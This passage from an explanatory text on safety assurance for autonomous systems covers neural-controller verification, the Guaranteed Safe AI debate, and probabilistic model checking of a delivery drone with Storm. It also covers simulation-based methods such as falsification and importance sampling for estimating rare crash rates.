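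Finally, a learned component may be too complex to model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares this to a physicist who can write down a method for steering a rocket, but not the method by which they recognise their own mother. Similarly, nobody can define "pedestrian" as a formula over pixels, so nobody can prove that a network detects every pedestrian. Engineers usually put a summary into the model instead, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a pedestrian in one camera frame. The summary doesn't show which pedestrians the network misses. If they are mostly people pushing bicycles, looking again may not help, because the network may miss the same person in frame after frame.

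### Neural networks inside a control loop

Networks that only steer or brake can be small enough to analyse directly. Engineers can prove properties of such a network inside a control loop, where it repeatedly reads the vehicle's state and issues a command. To do this, they need a set of starting states and a plant model, the equations for how the vehicle responds to commands.

One common method is reachability analysis. Suppose a car is 48 to 50 metres from a stationary obstacle and travelling at 19 to 20 metres per second. The verification tool calculates bounds on the network's output for every state in those ranges at once. Say it finds that the network always brakes at 5 to 7 metres per second squared. The tool then uses the plant model to calculate that, a tenth of a second later, the car will be 46.0 to 48.1 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 18.3 to 19.5 metres per second.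 It repeats these steps until the car has stopped. If the distance range never reaches zero, no state in the starting ranges leads to a collision in the model.

The ranges have to be wide enough to include every possible state, so they usually include some impossible ones too, and this surplus can grow at each step. If the distance range reaches zero, the car may be on a collision course, or the calculated range may be too wide.

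*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reviews what this kind of verification can do. Researchers have used it on an emergency braking system whose controller learned by trial and error, and on many other network controllers in ARCH-COMP, a recurring competition for verification tools. Related tools work on networks that interpret images, and existing methods can now handle networks of the size common in control and perception. Competition results are good evidence about the tools but weaker evidence about vehicles, because the starting states and the plant model come with the problem, and nobody has to show that they match a real car on the road.

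A proof holds only for the starting conditions and the plant model it assumes. A proof for starting distances of 48 to 50 metres does not apply to a pedestrian who steps out at 15 metres. For a network that interprets images, the input set often consists of small changes to particular pictures, such as slightly different lighting, but a camera on a street will see much more than that. The plant model matters just as much. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres. If a wet road halves the braking, it needs 50 metres. A proof that used the dry-road figure would be mathematically valid, but the car could still hit the obstacle when the road is wet.

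Developers now put large general-purpose networks, known as foundation models, into vehicles and robots. Zheng and colleagues advise against trying to prove these networks correct, because they are too big, their tasks are too open-ended, and safety depends on how they interact with everything else. They instead propose putting explicit boundaries around the networks. A perception network would output a list of objects with positions and stated uncertainties, and engineers would verify the rules that act on the list. Engineers would also write a contract for the network, for instance that its position errors stay below half a metre in daylight, and prove that the planner is safe if the contract holds.

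The contract is then a claim about the world that someone has to test. Zheng and colleagues expect proofs to identify the assumptions and boundary conditions that most need testing, and failed tests to expose false assumptions. Bakirtzis and colleagues propose something similar, but both are plans, and nobody has yet shown the whole scheme working on a vehicle.

### The debate over Guaranteed Safe AI

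Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees of this kind to AI in general, including systems more intelligent than people. Their 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In their scheme, a "guaranteed safe" system needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
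- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The guarantee may be a proof that covers every case or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Either way, it is about the model, hence the words "relative to the world model".

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give strong enough guarantees, and they compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows the value of theory, but engineers also had evidence from the many bridges that had collapsed.

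Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that an adequate world model is possible. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about a real situation. Some defenders answer that physicists do know the basic laws behind everyday events, but even if they do, nobody can use those laws to calculate whether a child will run into the road.

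A model can be useful without being complete, provided that it errs on the side of caution. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates what might happen. For example, the drone's designers need not predict where a ground robot will go if they assume that it moves at no more than 2 metres per second. If a landing takes 10 seconds, any spot more than 20 metres from every robot is safe. The speed limit is still an assumption about the world, but it is a modest one that engineers can check. This caution reduces performance. In a busy street there may be no such spot, and a robotaxi that allowed for everything a pedestrian could physically do might never pull away from the kerb.

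Designers can allow for uncertainty about what a model includes, but no margin protects against something it leaves out. They can replace an uncertain parameter with a range. If they don't know whether two sensors, each with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, fail independently, they can assume the worst case, in which the sensors always fail together, though the second sensor then adds nothing to the guarantee. But allowing for faster missiles or noisier radar would not have helped the designers at Thule account for radar echoes from the moon. Defenders of the approach therefore add a monitor that switches the system to a safe mode when it detects signs that the model is wrong. On present evidence, the approach can guarantee narrow properties that depend on a few physical limits, as its defenders claim, but critics are right to doubt broad guarantees for open settings such as city streets.

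The system could also learn its world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act, while building a simpler symbolic version for verification tools to analyse. The paper argues that this is feasible because researchers can already learn such models and measure the error that the simplification introduces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, explain that good average accuracy may not be enough, because a planner that searches for the best action tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A learned simulator's validity also depends on its training data, whereas a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions that an engineer can check.

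The recent history of Safeguarded AI, a large programme, suggests where the approach is most practical. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the programme since 2024, at first with Dalrymple as director. It originally aimed to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a specialist machine-learning team because general AI systems were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. By May 2026, according to the new director, Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had moved the £18 million meant for that team's work into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged timely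 international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" than before.

The programme now starts with cybersecurity, and physical systems are to follow as the tools mature. The choice has good precedent in an earlier DARPA project, where verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, held up under sustained attack by testers. Proof has usually taken too much labour for large systems, but Ammann expects AI to change that. The claim about the world is also easier to support in cybersecurity, because a program's surroundings are largely other software and hardware that people designed.

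If proofs became easier to produce, the main source of doubt would be the claim about the world. Ammann writes that as verification grows, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit carefully. The programme, which ends in 2027, is therefore also funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and to check during operation whether observations still fit the model.

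## Building the first model

The first draft of a model is a description in words. Bakirtzis and colleagues ask for four parts:

- the modules of the system, which are mostly software, and what each one does
- the contexts in which the system should work
- mappings, which state what behaviour counts as success in each context
- the variations in its surroundings that the system should withstand.

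The idea comes from medicine. Kimmelman and London argue in *The Structure of Clinical Translation* that drug development mainly produces information and is more like a web than a pipeline.

For the ten-block drone, the modules could be the route planner, the radio and the landing routine. One context might be a suburb in dry weather. The mapping for that context would be that the parcel arrives and that at most 1 delivery in 100 involves an incident. The variations might include gusts up to a stated speed and ground robots that move unpredictably. The drone can keep flying when the wind picks up within the stated range, because that is a variation, but the operator needs a new approval to move it to the city, because that is a new context.

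The mappings need particular care because, according to Bakirtzis and colleagues, many failures of autonomous systems involve a system that works properly, but by a different definition of success from its users'. All four parts can be tentative at first, and engineers can change any of them later. If the drone does badly in the city, they can drop that context or add a module, such as a second radio.

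### Deciding what to leave out

The next decision is how much detail to include. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Orchard, a children's board game in which the players throw a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the trees. The model leaves out the number of players, because they all cooperate, and the basket, because only the fruit still on the trees determines who wins. An engineer modelling a drone can likewise leave out any detail that could not change the answer to the question being studied.

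Bakirtzis and colleagues similarly simplify their drone's surroundings, turning the streets into a grid in which each junction is one cell. They leave out the flight controller and assume it can fly the drone safely from one point to the next. They model the ground robot as moving at random because the drone's designer does not control it and may be unable to predict it.

Each simplification can make the model overstate or understate risk. The grid counts a drone and a robot in the same cell as a crash, even if they are several metres apart at a large junction, so it overstates that risk. Assuming a perfect flight controller understates the risk of missing a landing spot. Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that a drone that is unsafe in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in a real one. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, although a grid that overstates risk could make a safe drone look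 unsafe. Success in the grid is much weaker evidence than failure, because real streets contain hazards that the grid leaves out.

### Markov decision processes

Bakirtzis and colleagues recommend a Markov decision process, which describes a system that makes choices while chance also affects what happens. It has:

- a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state
- a set of actions, some or all of which are available in each state
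- for each state *s* and available action *a*, the probability P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) of moving to each possible next state *s*′
- labels that mark the states of interest, such as "crash" and "goal".

The probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, so the state must include anything in the past that affects the future, such as how much battery the drone has used. Each added detail multiplies the number of states. On a grid of 10 by 10 cells, the drone can be in 100 places, the robot can be in 100 and the link can be up or down, which gives 20,000 states. A second robot raises the number to 2 million, and 50 levels of battery charge raise it to 100 million.

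A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Once engineers fix the policy, only chance remains, and the model becomes a Markov chain. The model of the ten-block drone includes no choices, so it is a Markov chain from the start. Its 12 states are the ten blocks, "delivered" and "crash". From each block the drone moves to "crash" with probability *pq*, the chance that it loses its link and then lands on a robot. Otherwise it moves to the next block or, from the tenth, to "delivered".

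Early in a project, nobody knows the value of *p*. A parametric Markov decision process can leave it unspecified, because the transition probabilities are expressions containing parameters, such as 1 − *pq*. Substituting numbers for the parameters gives an ordinary Markov decision process. Bakirtzis and colleagues use parameters for three purposes: to represent a design choice, such as the error rate the designer will demand of a perception module; to describe a context, as *p* does; and to mark a gap in knowledge, such as how quickly a vehicle reacts in unusual conditions.

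Engineers can use the same parameter in many places to state that several unknown quantities are equal. In the ten-block model, *p* appears in every block, so its unknown value is the same throughout. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) explains why this matters for a drone that crosses a windy valley. If the model treats the wind at each location as a separate unknown, the analysis has to allow for the worst wind everywhere at once. Such weather is unrealistic, so the result may be far too pessimistic.

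### Writing the requirement

"Deliver the parcel safely" is too vague for a computer to check. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, expresses the requirement as ¬crash U goal, or "no crash until the drone reaches its goal". The operator U stands for "until". Storm's *Properties*, a documentation page for the software that Bakirtzis and colleagues used, defines *a* U *b* as true of a run if *b* holds at some point and *a* holds at every step before it.

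A drone fails this requirement if it crashes on the way or hovers for ever without reaching the goal. A drone that stayed in its depot would also fail, although it would meet the simpler requirement "never crash". However, "until" sets no deadline, so a drone that took a week to make a delivery would satisfy the formula. Engineers can add a limit, such as 50 steps, within which the drone must reach its goal.

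Each run either satisfies the formula or does not. Because chance affects the runs, the full requirement also needs a probability. For the ten-block drone it is

P≥0.99 [ ¬crash U goal ]

which means that at least 99% of deliveries must reach the goal without a crash. In this small model every delivery ends in success or a crash, so the formula allows exactly the 1 incident in 100 that the operator may have. In a larger model, a drone that ran out of battery on a roof would also fail the formula, although it had hit nothing. Engineers would then do better to write one requirement for crashes and another for late or missing parcels.

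The same notation can express more complicated tasks. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a 2025 review of the field, gives the example of a robot that must inspect three sensors, in any order, while avoiding a particular place.

### What a model checker computes

Storm is a probabilistic model checker, a program that takes a model and a requirement and calculates the probability that the modelled system meets the requirement. Starting from the first state, it finds every state the system can reach. It then sets up an equation for each one. If *x*(*s*) is the best achievable chance of success from state *s*, then *x* is 1 at the goal and 0 after a crash, and everywhere else

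*x*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *x*(*s*′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. In words, the chance of success from a state is the average of the chances from the states that may follow, under the best available action.

For the ten-block drone, a person can solve the equations by working backwards. With *p* at 5% and *q* at 2%, the chance of a crash in each block is 0.001. The drone therefore succeeds with probability 0.999 from the tenth block, 0.999² from the ninth, and 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.990, from the first.

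The "max" matters when the drone has a choice of route. Suppose one of the blocks is a busy square where a landing hits a robot with probability 0.1, and the drone can avoid it by flying through three ordinary blocks. At the same *p*, the crash risk is 0.5% across the square and about 0.3% on the detour, so the best policy takes the detour.

Storm's "Pmax" result gives the success rate under the best policy, but a learned planner may follow a different one. In the Orchard game, Volk and colleagues found that a policy designed to pick all the cherries succeeds 91% of the time, while the best policy for winning the game picks them all 77% of the time. To account for this difference, engineers can install the computed policy in the drone, or put the learned planner's actual choices into the model and check the resulting Markov chain. They can also ask for "Pmin", the success rate under the worst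 policy, and require even that to meet the limit.

Some robots already use these calculations while they operate. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a long-running project with mobile robots in offices and care homes. The robots' control software repeatedly checks such models as the map of the building changes.

*Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) sets out the main questions engineers can ask once a model has parameters: whether any parameter values meet the requirement, whether all values in a given range meet it, and where the boundary lies between values that meet it and values that don't. The documentation for Storm works through an example with two communication channels, each with an unknown reliability between 10% and 90%. The sender retries a few times and then gives up. If both channels are 85% reliable, it gives up in about 0.3%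 of cases. A much weaker requirement, that the sender gives up at most 99% of the time, does not hold for every combination of reliabilities. Storm proved that it holds over 95.3% of the range and left the other 4.7% undecided.

Sometimes the checker can return a formula that gives the probability for any parameter values. For the ten-block drone, the formula is (1 − 0.02*p*)¹⁰. These formulas can become enormous because the work of computing them grows exponentially with the number of parameters. According to Jansen and colleagues, proofs that cover a whole range work best with up to about 15 parameters, although other methods can search for a single good set of values among thousands.

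When a model has too many parameters for a proof, engineers can sample their values. Badings and colleagues modelled a drone's flight through a valley, using about 10,000 states and 900 weather parameters. They drew 5,000 random sets of weather conditions and used Storm to check whether the drone could reach its target safely with a probability of at least 90% under each set. The calculation took under ten minutes. With all wind directions equally likely, they concluded with 99.99% confidence that the drone would meet the requirement on at least 90.6% of days. When one direction was twice as likely as the others, the figure fell to about 77%. These results hold only if the assumed weather distribution is right and the drone knows each day's conditions before it chooses its policy.

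### The drone and the ground robot

Bakirtzis and colleagues apply the method to a drone and a ground robot that deliver parcels in the same streets. Their model combines the movements of the two machines with the state of the drone's radio link. The drone loses its link with probability *p*₁ and lands where it is. It stays on the ground until the link returns, which happens with probability *p*₂ at each step. A crash occurs when the robot and the landed drone are in the same cell.

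The recovery probability matters because a grounded drone is an obstacle. If *p*₂ is 0.5, the drone waits two steps on average, but if *p*₂ is 0.1 it waits ten, and the robot has more time to run into it.

In the article's scenario, the designer begins with little idea of either value. The designer assumes that both depend on signal strength and sets them equal, which leaves one parameter. Storm then computes the success rate under the best policy for each value of that parameter, and the lowest rate is about 93%.

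Bakirtzis and colleagues write that they can "certify" the 93% figure, but it depends heavily on the assumption that *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal. A weak signal should make the drone lose its link more often and recover it more slowly, so *p*₂ ought to fall as *p*₁ rises. Under the assumption, *p*₂ rises with *p*₁, so a drone that often loses its link also recovers it quickly. The calculation therefore leaves out the dangerous combination of frequent losses and slow recovery, which one would expect among concrete buildings. The 93% is the worst case only among the cases the assumption allows. Even if it were right, a failure rate of 7% would be seven times what the operator of the ten-block drone is allowed.

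The article then describes a hypothetical case in which later tests show that the two probabilities differ. The designer gives each its own parameter in the model and recalculates the success rate for combinations of the two. This change is easy because the states and actions stay the same. Designers should record assumptions such as *p*₁ = *p*₂ explicitly so that they can be checked against test results.

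The new results let the designer set a limit on something measurable. The article's example is *p*₁ ≤ 0.15, which matches the range Bakirtzis and colleagues expect in suburbs. In the city, the operator might need a better radio or more signal towers to meet this limit. The article does not derive 0.15 from a required success rate, so it is only an example of such a limit and has not been shown to be safe.

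A second version of the city has flat roofs where the drone can land but the robot cannot go. The drone's best policy is now to wait on a roof and cross to the next only when there is no risk of a collision. Bakirtzis and colleagues report that this policy succeeds whatever the values of *p*₁ and *p*₂. Strictly, *p*₂ must be above zero, because otherwise a drone that landed in the street would never take off again. The designer no longer needs to measure the radio link precisely, which saves a lot of testing.

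With the roofs, however, the drone depends instead on knowing where the robot is, so that it can tell when it is safe to cross. In an ordinary Markov decision process it always knows this, because a policy can use the complete state. Volk and colleagues point out that many real systems observe only part of the state, and that models of partial observation exist but take much longer to check. The result might not hold for a drone with a poor view of the street.

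The policy may also leave the drone waiting on a roof for a very long time if the robot stays near the goal. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest adding battery charge to the model, which could change the contexts in which they would accept the drone.

### The limit for the ten-block drone

The operator of the ten-block drone can now derive a limit on *p*. The chance of getting through one block without an incident is 1 − 0.02*p*, and the chance of getting through all ten is (1 − 0.02*p*)¹⁰. The requirement is therefore

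1 − (1 − 0.02*p*)¹⁰ ≤ 0.01

which gives *p* ≤ (1 − 0.99^(1/10)) / 0.02, or about 0.050. This is almost the same as the earlier estimate, which counted the average number of collisions. The new formula counts deliveries with at least one, and the two differ very little when collisions are rare.

The calculation is simple because it relies on many assumptions. The most important is that losing the link is independent of where the robots are. The formula should use the chance that a robot is underneath the drone when the link has just failed, which may differ from the chance at other times. Suppose the robots use the same radio network as the drone and stop when they lose it. They would then collect in the dead spots where the drone comes down. If this doubled the chance of a hit to 4%, the limit on *p* would fall to 2.5%.

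The operator also assumes that:

- *q* really is 2%. At 3%, the limit on *p* falls to 3.3%.
- The route has ten blocks. If the flight home counts too, there are twenty and the limit is 2.5%.
- *p* is the same in every block, the drone loses its link at most once per block, and one loss does not make another more likely.
- The drone notices every loss and lands at once, directly below.
- It takes off again without risk, and no robot runs into it while it is on the ground.
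- Landing on a robot is the only kind of incident. The drone never hits a person, a car or another drone.
- Retraining does not change how the drone flies or lands.

Some of these matter less than they seem to. If *p* varies from block to block, or an outage lasts for several blocks, the average numbers of landings and collisions can stay the same. Variation in *p* becomes dangerous when *q* varies with it, as in the earlier example of built-up and open blocks.

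### Other kinds of model

A Markov decision process suits questions about choices and chance, but engineers can also use other kinds of model. The effort figures in the table are rough judgements, because the effort depends on how much of the model a team can reuse.

| Kind of model | Cost | What engineers can prove | How they can refine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State diagram without probabilities | Low, since it needs only the states and the possible moves between them | Whether a crash can happen at all | Add states and moves |
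| Parametric Markov decision process | Moderate, but the number of states grows quickly with detail | The probability of success, sometimes for a whole range of parameter values | Estimate the parameters from data, or add states |
| Physical equations | Moderate to high, since they need measured masses, forces and delays | That no starting state in a given range leads to a collision | Measure again, or add terms for wind and wear |
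| Simulator | High to build, low for each run | Usually only statistical limits, from many runs | Add streets, sensors and behaviours |
| Learned world model | High in data and computing, low in manual work | Little directly, though a simpler symbolic version may allow proofs | Retrain it on new data |

A state diagram of the ten-block drone would show only that a crash is possible, which the operator already knows. It would not show whether the rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. But a state diagram is enough when the design removes the danger altogether, as in the rooftop result. If no sequence of events leads to a crash, the probabilities of the events don't matter. Zheng and colleagues describe a related structure for systems with learned components, the behaviour tree, which arranges the system's decisions in an explicit hierarchy. Some of its nodes can be neural networks, and engineers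 can still use temporal logic to prove properties of the whole tree.

Physical equations cover what the grid leaves out, such as whether a drone descending in a crosswind will drift out of its cell. They support the reachability proofs described earlier for braking cars. An engineer could use them to justify the assumption that the drone lands directly below, and keep the simpler model for everything else.

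Simulators can include the most detail and can run the drone's real software, but each run covers only one set of circumstances. To support the 1-in-100 limit at 95% confidence, the operator would need 299 simulated deliveries with no failures, and another 299 for each further value of *p*. The formula covers every value at once. A simulator is far more useful than a 12-state model, though, for studying how the drone's camera performs when the sun is low.

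A learned world model saves engineers from writing the rules of the street by hand, but they need to check its accuracy separately. It is also harder to correct, because retraining a network may alter its predictions anywhere, whereas an engineer can change the recovery probability in a Markov decision process and know that nothing else has changed. Zheng and colleagues prefer explicit models, in which objects, positions and relations have stated meanings that people can query and compare with a specification.

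General-purpose AI can also reduce the work of building an explicit model by writing a first draft. Zheng and colleagues propose using it to suggest states, requirements and missing assumptions from documents, while separate tools check each draft and return the errors for correction. These checks should catch contradictions and impossible requirements, but someone who knows the streets still has to check that the draft fits them.

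For most projects, it makes sense to combine a small probabilistic model of the overall risk with more detailed models of the assumptions that the risk estimate depends on most.

### Signs of a bad first model

Engineers can catch some mistakes before any test flight. Volk and colleagues recommend simulating a few runs and looking at a diagram of the states before checking any requirement. Engineers can also try extreme values of *p* for which they know the answer. With *p* at 0, the ten-block drone should have no incidents, and with *p* at 1 it should have one on about 18% of deliveries. If the checker reports perfect safety when the drone lands in every block, the modeller has probably left out the step from landing to crash.

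A strange policy is another warning, since the checker will find any gap in the requirement. For example, a drone that waits on a roof indefinitely satisfies the formula, which shows that the requirement needs a deadline and the model needs to include the battery.

A result may also depend too much on a number nobody has measured. In the Orchard game, the best policy wins 63% of the time with a fair die. When Volk and colleagues let each face's probability differ from one sixth by up to 1/36, the win rate could be anywhere from 43% to 80%. The die's possible bias affected the result much more than how the players chose their fruit. An engineer who sees a range like that should measure the die before working on the strategy.

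A model with too much detail may be too large to check. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, a 2020 paper on the software, lists running out of computing resources as a possible result, alongside yes and no. Storm's developers explain that most techniques hold the entire model in memory and solve very large systems of equations. Engineers can sometimes merge states that behave identically, which shrank the Orchard model by 95% without changing its answers. Otherwise, they have to leave out some detail.

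Once the drone flies, the clearest sign that the model is wrong is an event the model rules out. If the drone lands while its link is working, no value of *p* can explain the landing, so the model needs a new transition.

If the assumption that link losses and robots are unrelated is wrong, there may be no such sign, since *p* and *q* can both look right when the operator measures them separately. To find the error before it leads to collisions, someone has to record where the robots are each time the link fails.

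## Using the model to choose tests

The operator of the ten-block drone now has a model and a limited number of test flights. Engineers can use the model to find which unknown numbers are most worth measuring, search a simulator for crashes, estimate the rate of rare crashes from fewer runs, and derive test cases and their expected results.

### Measuring what the answer depends on

Engineers first list the range of values that the existing data allow for each parameter. They then recalculate the model's answer at both ends of each range, holding the other parameters at their best estimates. They next measure the parameter that changes the answer most, especially if it can push the answer over the limit. After each round of tests, they repeat the calculation with the new ranges.

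Suppose that in 250 test deliveries the drone crossed 2,500 blocks, lost its link 100 times and hit a robot twice. The best estimates give about 0.8 incidents per 100 deliveries, within the limit of 1.

| Parameter | Best estimate | Range at 95% confidence | Incidents per 100 deliveries over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of losing the link in a block | 4% | 3.2% to 4.8% | 0.64 to 0.96 |
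| *q*, chance that a landing hits a robot | 2% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0.10 to 2.8 |

The two parameters matter equally in the formula, but the operator knows *p* fairly well and *q* hardly at all. More flights to measure *p* would not show whether the drone meets the limit. With *p* at 4%, the drone meets it if *q* is no more than 2.5%. If *q* is really 2%, the operator would need about 3,000 landings to show that it is below 2.5%, and an ordinary delivery produces only 0.4 landings on average.

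Because the model separates losing the link from hitting a robot, the operator can measure *q* without waiting for either. In each block, a camera can record whether a robot would have been underneath if the drone had come down there. That gives ten observations per delivery, or 3,000 in 300 deliveries. The observations are not fully independent, and the operator still has to compare them with where the robots are when the link is actually lost.

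Varying one parameter at a time can also miss a dangerous combination, such as a link that fails often and recovers slowly. When a model has only a few parameters, engineers can try their extreme values together.

### Searching a simulator for failures

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system break a safety requirement (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A disturbance is anything in the surroundings that the search may change, such as a gust of wind. The methods for these tasks treat the system as a black box, so they work even when nobody can analyse the neural network inside it. *Algorithms for Validation*, a new textbook, teaches them alongside formal methods.

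A falsification search for the drone could go like this:

1. State the requirement precisely: the drone never touches a robot.
2. List the disturbances: gusts, the robots' turns and the moments when the link fails.
3. Choose a score for how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the drone and a robot.
4. Run the simulator, change the disturbances, keep the changes that lower the score, and repeat until the distance reaches zero.

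The score lets the search use near misses. If the closest approach was six metres, and making the link fail half a second later reduces it to four, the search continues in that direction. Trying every sequence is infeasible because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. Three possible disturbances at each of 50 steps give about 7 × 10²³ sequences.

Much of the research concerns how to find failures with fewer simulations. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) treats the search as a route-planning problem and extends partial runs instead of starting each from scratch. In an experiment on a simulated car with a neural-network controller, this worked better than the alternatives. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical approximation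 to the results so far and uses it to predict where failures lie, which helps when each simulation is slow or expensive.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, whereas a falsification search may find a crash that requires a very unlikely series of events. A learning program chooses a disturbance at each step, and the logarithm of that disturbance's probability is added to the program's score. Rarer disturbances therefore lower the score more. A run that ends without a failure receives a large extra penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total score is also the most probable.

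For example, suppose the drone crashes in a freak gust, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and scores −9.2. It also crashes when two ordinary events coincide, each with a probability of 1 in 50. These events score −3.9 each, or −7.8 together, so the program ranks the second crash higher, and engineers should usually fix that one first.

Both methods find individual failures but don't measure the overall risk. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that a falsification search often finds only one failure, perhaps the most likely or the most severe, and misses others. Engineers can fix that failure and search again, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a failure. Engineers also have to check whether a simulated crash could happen in the real world.

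### Making rare failures common

Suppose a simulated crash happens in one run in a million, and engineers want to estimate that rate. If *P* is the true rate and they make *N* ordinary runs, the relative error (the standard error divided by *P*) is

√[(1 − *P*) / (*N P*)]

For a relative error of 10%, *N* must be about 100/*P*, which is 100 million runs.

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent and then corrects for it. Engineers draw each run *x* from an altered distribution *g* instead of the ordinary distribution *f*. They then give each failure a weight of *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) and estimate

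*P̂* = (1/*N*) Σ [*f*(*xᵢ*)/*g*(*xᵢ*)] × *Fᵢ*

where *Fᵢ* is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 otherwise. A crash that the altered simulator makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Now suppose that 10% of the altered runs fail and that every failure has the same weight. The weight must be 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. The relative error becomes √[0.9/(0.1*N*)], which is 3/√*N*, so 900 runs are enough to bring it down to 10%. If 90 of them fail, the estimate is 90 × 0.00001/900, or one in a million.

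Real cases fall short of this because weights are seldom equal. The ten-block drone illustrates how much that matters. With *p* at 5% and *q* at 2%, engineers could make collisions more common in a simulator by raising either number to 50%:

| Simulated conditions | Runs needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 |
| *q* raised to 50% | 510 |
| *p* raised to 50% | 210,000 |

Raising *q* cuts the number of runs needed by about 95%, but raising *p* makes the simulation 21 times less efficient than changing neither. In ordinary conditions, most collisions happen on deliveries with one or two lost links. With *p* at 50%, a typical delivery has five lost links, and only 1% of deliveries have exactly one. A collision after one lost link has a weight of about 32, while a collision after five has a weight of 0.00025, so the estimate depends on a handful of runs.

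The best possible *g* would produce only failures, in the proportions in which they really occur. Corso and colleagues show that the estimate would then have no error, but to construct this *g*, engineers would need to know every failure and the value of *P*, which is the number they are trying to estimate. Long runs are also difficult because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step, so small mismatches multiply.

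A more dangerous problem arises when *g* never produces some kind of failure. The estimate then omits that failure, and the results don't show that it is missing. Mixing in ordinary runs partly solves this. If half the runs come from *f*, no weight can exceed 2, which limits the harm a badly chosen *g* can do. DNV, which sells assurance services, presents this choice in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* as a slider between normal operation and "aggressive failure hunting".

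### Accelerated tests of cars

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applies importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. The simulated cars around the vehicle under test normally drive as recorded human drivers do. At critical moments, the software picks the car that poses the greatest danger, and a neural network sets the probability that this car makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. Each altered choice changes the weight of the run.

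The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. They rewarded it for making the estimate of the crash rate less variable. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of causing as many crashes as possible, because almost none of the training data related to a crash. The "dense" version of reinforcement learning deletes the uneventful moments and joins the rest together. In that task it discarded 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

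On simulated 400-metre stretches of two-lane highway, ordinary testing needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. The new method needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. With the new method, about 1 run in 300 ended in a crash, compared with 1 in 6 million in ordinary traffic. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,300 runs would have been enough, so unequal weights made the test roughly ten times longer. On 25-kilometre drives the reduction was smaller, about 940-fold.

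Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while a simulator surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary testing would take more than 20 million runs. This is strong evidence that the method efficiently estimates the crash rate *in the simulated traffic*. The simulation varied the road layout and the moving vehicles but left out other conditions, such as weather.

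*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller procedure that several of the same researchers have since built. The first stage is something like a driving test, with known situations at several levels of difficulty. The second stage puts the vehicle in open simulated traffic to estimate its crash rate and look for unknown failures. To choose which of the surrounding cars should drive dangerously, the software multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre by the chance that it causes a crash. A lane change with a probability of 1% and a 10% chance of causing a crash scores 0.001, while a wild swerve with a probability of 0.01% and a 90% chance scores only 0.00009. The software calculates these crash chances for a human driver instead of the vehicle under test. Because they may be wrong for the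 vehicle, the procedure mixes the dangerous behaviour with ordinary driving.

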